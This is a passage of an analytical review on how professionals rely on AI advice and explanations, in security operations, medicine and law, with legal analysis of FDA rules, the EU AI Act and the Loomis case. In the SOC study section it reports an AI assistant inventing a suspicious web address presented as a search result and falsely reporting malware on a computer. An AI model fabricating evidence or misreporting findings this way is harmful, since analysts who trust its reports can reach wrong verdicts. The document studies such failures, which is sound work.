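Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed what analysts did with AI advice in their daily work. Two of the researchers worked for 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an assistant based on a language model. It looked up evidence about an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose, and the researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

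The analysts used at least part of the draft text in 91% of cases but accepted the verdict in only 67%. Reusing an explanation is therefore a poor measure of agreement with the advice. The paper's counts give this breakdown:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst's verdict: benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 alerts) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 alerts) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

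The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts but questioned about a quarter of the malicious ones, a pattern similar to that in Microsoft's trial. They may have been right every time, but nobody checked the alerts independently, so it is unknown whether any of the 38 was a missed attack.

Local knowledge explains many of the changes to uncertain verdicts. Fifteen of the 26 alerts that analysts changed from uncertain to benign concerned a Cloudflare tunnel, a way of making a computer reachable from the internet. The assistant treated the connections as unusual, but the analysts knew that students on this network often set up such tunnels. An explanation based only on the logs would leave out this fact, and an analyst new to the university might not notice.

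At first, the assistant described the results of its searches in text. The descriptions were correct, but the analysts didn't want to rely on them, and one repeated the searches by hand. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted. Analysts used the assistant on three alerts in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those 105 cases.

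Banstola and colleagues attribute the increase to verifiability. The language model could make up a sentence about a search result, but it couldn't produce the screenshot, which came from separate software. Convenience may also have contributed, because these analysts always attached screenshots to their reports and no longer had to take all of them by hand. The researchers also made other changes to the assistant, and individual analysts' working hours varied.

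A screenshot can prove what a search returned, but not that the verdict is correct. In seven cases, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. In five of these, they had the same evidence but disagreed about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern.

In one of the seven cases, the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background information, and the assistant mistakenly reported that the malware was on the university's computer. In another case, it invented a suspicious web address that looked like a real search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

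### What analysts say about explanations

Rastogi and colleagues collected 248 survey responses from security professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. The study recorded their opinions and didn't test whether they would follow wrong advice, but this willingness is risky because the false justifications in Microsoft's trial were also relevant to the emails.

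One analyst reasoned that if explanations were right 60% of the time, they would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on them. But missed attacks often go unnoticed, so analysts would learn mostly about false alarms.

The interviewees also wanted different amounts of detail. Junior analysts preferred short summaries and recommended actions, while those who hunt for hidden threats wanted more of the model's workings. One interviewee said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Rastogi and colleagues graded interview statements for trust and detail, then drew a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The peak shows where analysts say they trust the AI most, but they might make their best decisions at a different level of detail.

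Analysts may also value an explanation that shows them something new. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov showed ten people from a security operations centre SHAP and LIME explanations of an alert about a network scan, a search for ways into a system. One interviewee said the explanations highlighted features "I never would have thought of checking" and would speed up the work. But the group as a whole thought the machine-learning alert saved no time compared with a conventional alert with a readable rule, and required more knowledge. An unfamiliar feature could be a useful clue or a quirk of the model's training data, and an analyst who has never checked it will find it hard to tell which.

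Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 professionals and used the term "explanation load" for the added work of reading AI explanations. The AI reduced the number of raw events people had to examine, but they then had to read and verify its confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the evidence came from. Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, describes a survey of 856 professionals that found a similar shift in effort towards verifying AI output.

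Singh's larger study, with 32 interviews, adds a reason people might want explanations that don't improve their decisions. According to University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a news story written by AI and edited by staff, professionals also ask whether they could defend a decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. A written rationale may help with that even if the decision is wrong. An analyst who follows the AI's advice and keeps its reasons on file can show them to an auditor, while one who overrides it may have to write their own justification.

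Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security professionals from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance on AI the most serious of five risks presented to them. Their main fear was that an analyst would trust a wrong all-clear, and most wanted language models to err towards false alarms. Many asked for reasons and sources so that they could check the AI's conclusions. Others warned that citations can be unreliable and that a model's reasoning can sound convincing even when its answer is wrong. These were judgements about risk, though a few interviewees also admitted that they didn't always verify AI output.

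### Reliance over many alerts

One manager told Thurner and colleagues how over-reliance might develop. People use a language model in daily life and then at work, find that it performs well, and skip a review because that is easier. They skip more reviews until the model is making decisions nobody formally handed over to it. The professionals in Singh's interviews instead described trust that rose after visible successes and fell after errors.

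Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, looked for such changes in behaviour. Participants, not all of them professional analysts, assessed a series of simulated alerts with an AI's recommendations and brief explanations. Some accepted more recommendations and decided faster as the session went on. Others became sceptical after misleading early recommendations, and kept checking and overriding the AI even when its later advice was correct. Both habits tended to last once formed. Participants were also more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations than cautiously worded ones, whatever the quality of the alert.

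The paper attributes the lasting scepticism to early errors, but the study's design makes this hard to establish. Every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, so the misleading advice came at the same point for all of them. The sceptics may have been the people who noticed the errors, perhaps because they knew more or were more careful from the start. To test the effect of early errors, researchers would need to randomly vary when they occurred. Malamas and Koutras also don't report how many people took part.

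Microsoft's trial can't fill this gap, because each analyst judged only 25 emails, whereas an analyst at work might use the agent for months.

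## Presentations designed to improve reliance

Adding reasons to an AI recommendation has rarely been enough to make professionals reject wrong advice, so some researchers have instead changed how they present the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides their designs into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help people judge how reliable the AI is.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

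Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people decide whether to follow an AI's advice based on a general impression of its competence, and seldom examine each explanation. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think, as a diagnostic checklist does.

One experiment tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions and explanations on 199 people recruited online. In the first, participants answered and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement for it. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When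 it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and participants could notice this omission by looking at the photograph.

| Participants who found the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

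The forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they also used correct suggestions less. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than waiting.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do on meals the AI got wrong, so choosing hospital software by user satisfaction could be a mistake. The benefit of forcing was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. On meals the AI got wrong, they gave a fully correct answer, including the best replacement, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For other people, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due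 to chance.

Experts bring more knowledge to a first answer, but they may also be reluctant to change it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first used AI advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. In the dermatology experiments, seeing the advice first seemed to make people defer to it more.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to assess each written case independently, then combine its assessment with the physician's in a table listing agreements, disagreements and criticisms of each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 first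 answered using ordinary reference sources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who decided first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference in final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 in favour of seeing the AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also took 57 seconds less per case, but this difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

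Deciding before consulting the AI had no visible benefit in this trial, perhaps because the AI alone scored 87% and following it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors and didn't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether either order protects physicians from an AI's mistakes. Among physicians who decided first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

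Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, because plain GPT-4 had not significantly helped physicians in an earlier trial with the same cases. But the new trial had no group using plain GPT-4, and 8% of its physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Physicians in the trial who decided first pasted their answers into the conversation before the AI gave its second opinion. The AI's list was meant to be independent, but it included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Instructions to disregard the physician's answer didn't prevent this. Software could prevent it by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

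### Warnings about particular recommendations

Wrong advice from language models can mislead even doctors trained to use them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 such doctors in Pakistan, wrong recommendations lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. The same team then tested a behavioural nudge, a change to the screen that encourages doctors to scrutinise the advice without restricting what they can do.

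*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 72 physicians. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half the advice was therefore wrong. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's protocol on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

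- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging evidence from practising doctors, but the figure combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice, or whether red and orange lights made physicians doubt correct advice. The score also covers more than the diagnosis, including the supporting and opposing findings and the next steps.

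The term "nudge" understates what this design does, because the light gives doctors new information, namely ratings from three other models. A physician could score higher just by distrusting every recommendation marked red, without examining any of them more carefully. The other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes on its own, since language models can miss the same errors and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1.

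A red light is less likely to mark a wrong recommendation when the AI is more accurate, and the same is true of a flaw in an explanation. Suppose the light appears for 70% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, one with a red light has a 78% chance of being wrong, but if only 10% are wrong, that chance falls to 28%. Doctors would then see 18 false warnings for every seven true ones.

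People may stop reading warnings that appear too often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which are reasons against the AI's recommendation. Showing them only when people's trust in the AI was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting it led to worse results than showing none.

### Evidence without a verdict

A warning about an AI's answer still leaves the decision centred on that answer. The usual approach, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes as "recommend and defend", can fix a person's attention on one possibility. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, which normally gives no answer. It may filter out unlikely options, but the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and asks for the evidence for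 and against each. A doctor could ask about pneumonia and then heart failure without learning which the AI favours. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents an evaluative AI tool for skin cancer diagnoses.

Le and colleagues measure the evidence with this formula, where x is a finding and h is a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

If 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fever and 30% of comparable patients without pneumonia do, the ratio is 2, so a fever doubles the odds of pneumonia. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the hypothesis. If the findings are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the software can add up their weights.

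The team tested this approach on 302 lay people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and the third saw evidence for and against all three prices with no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
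|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence on every option greatly reduced agreement with wrong predictions and took no longer. The researchers call the increase in under-reliance small, but its importance depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with showing the prediction, this design prevented agreement with 20.6% of wrong predictions and 6.6% of right ones. At those rates, it would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right price. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would give roughly four or more fewer correct answers per 100 cases.

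Hiding the verdict also doesn't correct misleading evidence. In a follow-up, all the evidence about one house pointed to a medium price when the right answer was high, and everyone who saw the evidence on every option chose medium.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) applies evaluative AI to intrusion detection. The tool learned from simulated analysts which groups of data, such as packet counts, are useful for which alerts. It shows the user only those groups, with SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack and no recommended answer. Thirteen people, nearly all new to intrusion detection, classified four alerts with the tool's selection and four with all the data on screen. They were right 86.5% of the time and took 142 seconds per alert with the selection, compared with 65.4% and 187 seconds with all the data.

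Neither condition included a verdict, so the experiment shows the value of selecting evidence but doesn't test whether withholding an answer helps. The gain was 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on one type of alert, harmless traffic that a model had mistaken for an attack. The tool's own analysis was right about one of the three alerts of this type, so participants may simply have followed its evidence in those seven cases. When participants could also switch to the full data, their accuracy fell back to 65.4%, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired.

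### Stated limits and cited evidence

Developers can also describe a system's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura and colleagues gave their 418 lay participants one of five introductions to the skin-lesion AI. The most cautionary one showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction. Compared with an introduction without examples, it changed participants' trust in individual predictions but had no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole.

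The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added only 3%. But part of that difference is automatic, because if everybody reports about 70% trust, the trust of people who happen to see a less accurate set of predictions will match the AI's performance less closely. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%. Participants also made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether disclosure would help anyone reject a wrong one.

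Another approach is to cite specific evidence for each answer. In the trivia tournament, explanations that cited clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers more often. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the AI systems' explanations, and only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both whether an AI was right and whether players chose its answer. In one round, a team's answer matched that of a system reporting 95% confidence. The players switched to the correct answer from a system reporting 80% because they trusted its citation more.

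These players were experts at trivia, not medicine or security. They named an explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of revised answers. The researchers also didn't assign explanations at random, so easier questions may have produced both better citations and more correct answers.

People seem willing to open sources. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 64% of participants opened both source documents for every claim they checked, and only three of 208 opened none. Participants used the AI's answer 73% of the time when it was right, but also 36% of the time when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

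### Comparing the designs

| Design | Participants | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing thought before or about the advice | 199 lay people | 52%, up from 36% | About 5 points of accuracy (estimate) | 30 seconds per case in the waiting version |
| Physician decides before the AI | 70 physicians | Not measured | Not measured | 57 to 92 seconds more per case |
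| Benchmark accuracy and warning light | 72 physicians | Not separated (overall score up 7.6 points) | Not separated | Unknown |
| Evidence on every option, no verdict | 302 lay people | 47%, up from 26% | 24%, up from 18% | No significant difference |
| Selected evidence, no verdict | 13 people, mostly non-experts | Not applicable | Not applicable | 45 seconds less per alert |
| General statement of limits | 418 lay people | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |
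| Citations of specific evidence | 23 trivia experts | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison | Unknown |

Only two of these experiments measured both how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, and both tested lay people. In each, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. The designs are therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful. For doctors, the warning light has the best evidence, although nobody can yet tell from its 7.6-point benefit how much wrong advice it helped them reject.

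### A rewritten recommendation

Take the 71-year-old man with a cough, for whom the software reports only "pneumonia likely". In a redesigned version, the doctor would first enter a leading diagnosis, while the AI assessed the case without access to it. The screen would then show a verdict, a warning colour and the evidence on the main alternatives. The details here are invented:

> Pneumonia is more likely than heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.
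>
> Orange: three other models have an average confidence of 88% in this verdict.

| Finding, linked to its source | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the lower right lung, outlined on the X-ray | For | Against | Possible |
| Temperature of 38.4 °C | For | Against | Possible |
| Raised C-reactive protein | For | Possible | Possible |
| Normal white-cell count | Against | Possible | Possible |
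| Scan for a clot | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not done |

The original list of factors would have given the doctor no reason to think of a clot. This table shows that a clot is compatible with every finding and that nobody has looked for one. Each finding links to the image or test result, so the doctor can check it quickly.

The AI's recommendation stays on the screen because, if the AI is usually accurate, hiding it would probably cause more errors than it prevented. The warning colour is specific to the patient being assessed, which makes it more useful than a general statement that the software can make mistakes. The threshold for showing the warning would need testing at the hospital's own error rate, so that false warnings don't greatly outnumber true ones.

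Reading the full table for every X-ray would take too long in a busy emergency department. The software could open the table automatically only when the doctor and the AI disagree or when the light is red or orange, and otherwise leave it one click away. However, a case would get no extra scrutiny if the doctor and all the models made the same mistake.

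## Legal duties to explain a recommendation

Some laws that call for reasons behind AI recommendations help a professional check the advice before acting on it, and others help the person affected by a decision contest it afterwards. In the bail example, the judge needs to see the points for the pending charge during the hearing. If a court had already dismissed that charge, the 21-year-old needs the same information afterwards to contest the decision.

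Any true and relevant fact can help a professional check a recommendation, but someone contesting a decision needs to know what the software based its recommendation on. That person needs this information only after the decision, so it doesn't have to appear on the professional's screen.

### The US exemption for reviewable software

US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if doctors can review the grounds for its advice. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. Software must meet four criteria:

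- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The chest X-ray software fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well it explains its results. A program that lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms could qualify as non-device software, but an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could not. The FDA reasons that a doctor who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions,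 increases under time pressure. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings, which leaves developers unsure whether their software qualifies.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Its users have enough time and training to review its advice, but the program doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, give details of its datasets or show which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA would therefore regulate it as a device. Software that suggests treatments for end-stage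 kidney disease can avoid regulation as a device if, among other things, it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a named guideline.

The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they concern what software enables a doctor to do. The agency suggests usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't ask developers to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations. It also sets no specific test of whether the variables on the screen determined the output. This matters for language models, whose written reasons often omit a decisive influence. The exemption concerns only what the professional can review, so it gives patients no right to an explanation.

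### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for the people who use high-risk systems and the people affected by them. The European Commission's current text of Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or court. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities for explaining its output. A provider could therefore comply without giving reasons for every recommendation, if deployers can interpret the output in another way.

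The European Commission's text of Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk directly. The trial in Pakistan supports their doubt, since wrong recommendations lowered scores even among doctors trained to use AI.

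Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to help people contest decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision with AI advice. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

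Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on whether a system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as the administration of justice, or is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device.

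| Provision | Software that helps a judge apply the law | Chest X-ray software | Phishing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for the deployer | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Not covered |
| Article 14: human oversight | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Not covered |
| Article 86: explanation for the affected person | Since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect | Not covered | Not covered |

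The amendment didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system meets the definition until then.

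Under the amendment, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this could also exempt many current systems from Article 86. A defendant in December 2026 may therefore find the Article 86 right hard to use, even though it is formally in force.

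The rules for medical devices could also weaken before they take effect. The European Union has instructed the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that the Commission can limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14.

### What a meaningful explanation contains

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation, according to a commentary by the research programme AlgoSoc. The Court of Justice of the EU described a meaningful explanation in more detail on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

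An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

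This is a kind of counterfactual explanation. If a credit register wrongly lists an unpaid bill, and the customer learns that she would have been approved without it, she can dispute the bill. Counterfactuals confused the judges in the pretrial experiment, but they are directly useful to someone trying to reverse a refusal. A company could still choose which counterfactual to give, and mention only the bill to avoid an argument about the customer's address.

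The requirement to explain what the assessor *actually applied* means the explanation must be faithful. A language model's plausible account of a credit score would not seem to meet this requirement unless it matched the procedure used to produce the score.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved.

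The ruling is narrower in scope than Article 86 because the GDPR right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation whose staff approve nearly every AI recommendation may therefore still have a duty to explain its decisions, even though a person signs them. Criminal courts generally fall under a separate EU directive on data protection.

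### State v. Loomis

American defendants have had less success against trade secrecy. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy. He had seen the scores and the answers used to calculate them, but the developer treated the weights and the method of calculation as trade secrets.

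In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his answers and criminal record for mistakes and that the sentencing judge had seen no more of COMPAS than he had. Checking the inputs can reveal an error, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else, but it doesn't help a defendant who suspects that the formula gives a correct input too much weight. The PSA's weights are public, so a defendant can challenge both the inputs and the weights.

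The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding, for example, whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison or what conditions of supervision to set. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must state other factors that independently support the sentence. This boundary is hard to enforce because a judge who has seen a high score can be influenced by it and still cite other reasons for the sentence.

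The court also required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- The developer's claim of trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
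- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments, such as those about treatment and supervision, and not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason for general caution, but because they are the same for every defendant, they can't help the judge tell an accurate score from a misleading one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

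In both *Loomis* and C-203/22, a company claimed that its method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without anyone outside the company examining the formula, while the EU ruling requires an authority or court to see the disputed information before deciding what to release. The Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

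### Recommendations to security analysts

No comparable duty appears to cover recommendations to security analysts in the US or the EU. The FDA's condition applies only to medical software. Annex III of the AI Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but the Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity purposes. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 gives people affected by high-risk infrastructure systems no right to an explanation.

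Cybersecurity laws such as the EU's NIS2 directive require many organisations to manage risks and report serious incidents, but they don't oblige a vendor to tell an analyst why its AI agent cleared an email. A company that wants reasons has to ask for them in its contract. The AI Act's literacy rule does cover security teams, because it applies to all providers and deployers of AI, but the EU weakened it in 2026. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

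If a security tool flags an employee for suspected data theft, the employee may have more rights than the analyst who reads the alert. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so an employer who dismissed someone based on such a system's output might owe that person an explanation under Article 86.

### Whether mandatory reasons increase over-reliance

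Khanna and colleagues argue that transparency mandates can harm decisions, because the medical students they studied accepted more wrong AI advice when it came with reasons. They want regulators to permit selective explanation, such as withholding reasons when the AI is less confident, and to require randomised trials instead of prescribing particular forms of transparency.

It overstates the law to say that the AI Act mandates explanations for high-risk systems and that the FDA requires interpretability. Article 13 of the Act mentions a system's capacity to explain its output only where applicable, and the US condition applies only to developers who want their software to fall outside device regulation. Both sets of rules leave developers free to add accuracy figures for different groups of patients, or to use a readable model.

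The criticism applies more strongly to the US exemption. Software that qualifies avoids device regulation partly because a doctor can review its advice independently. If reasons make doctors less likely to catch errors, the exemption removes regulation and also weakens the doctor's review. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in practice, because the students saw much less information than the FDA recommends. They weren't given validation results or descriptions of the data, which might have made them more cautious.

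The criticism is much weaker when the explanation is meant to help someone contest a decision. A customer refused by a company or a defendant detained by a judge doesn't decide whether to follow the AI's advice, and has a strong motive to look for mistakes. Withholding reasons whenever the AI was unsure would deny them to the people most likely to have a valid complaint. A hospital or court worried about over-reliance could hide the reasons from the professional and still give them to the person affected.

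Persuasive reasons could still do some harm at that stage by convincing someone to drop a valid complaint. Lay people may be especially vulnerable if they have no lawyer or other adviser to examine the reasons. Reliance rates can't measure this harm, so researchers would need to compare how many wrong decisions people get overturned with and without an explanation.
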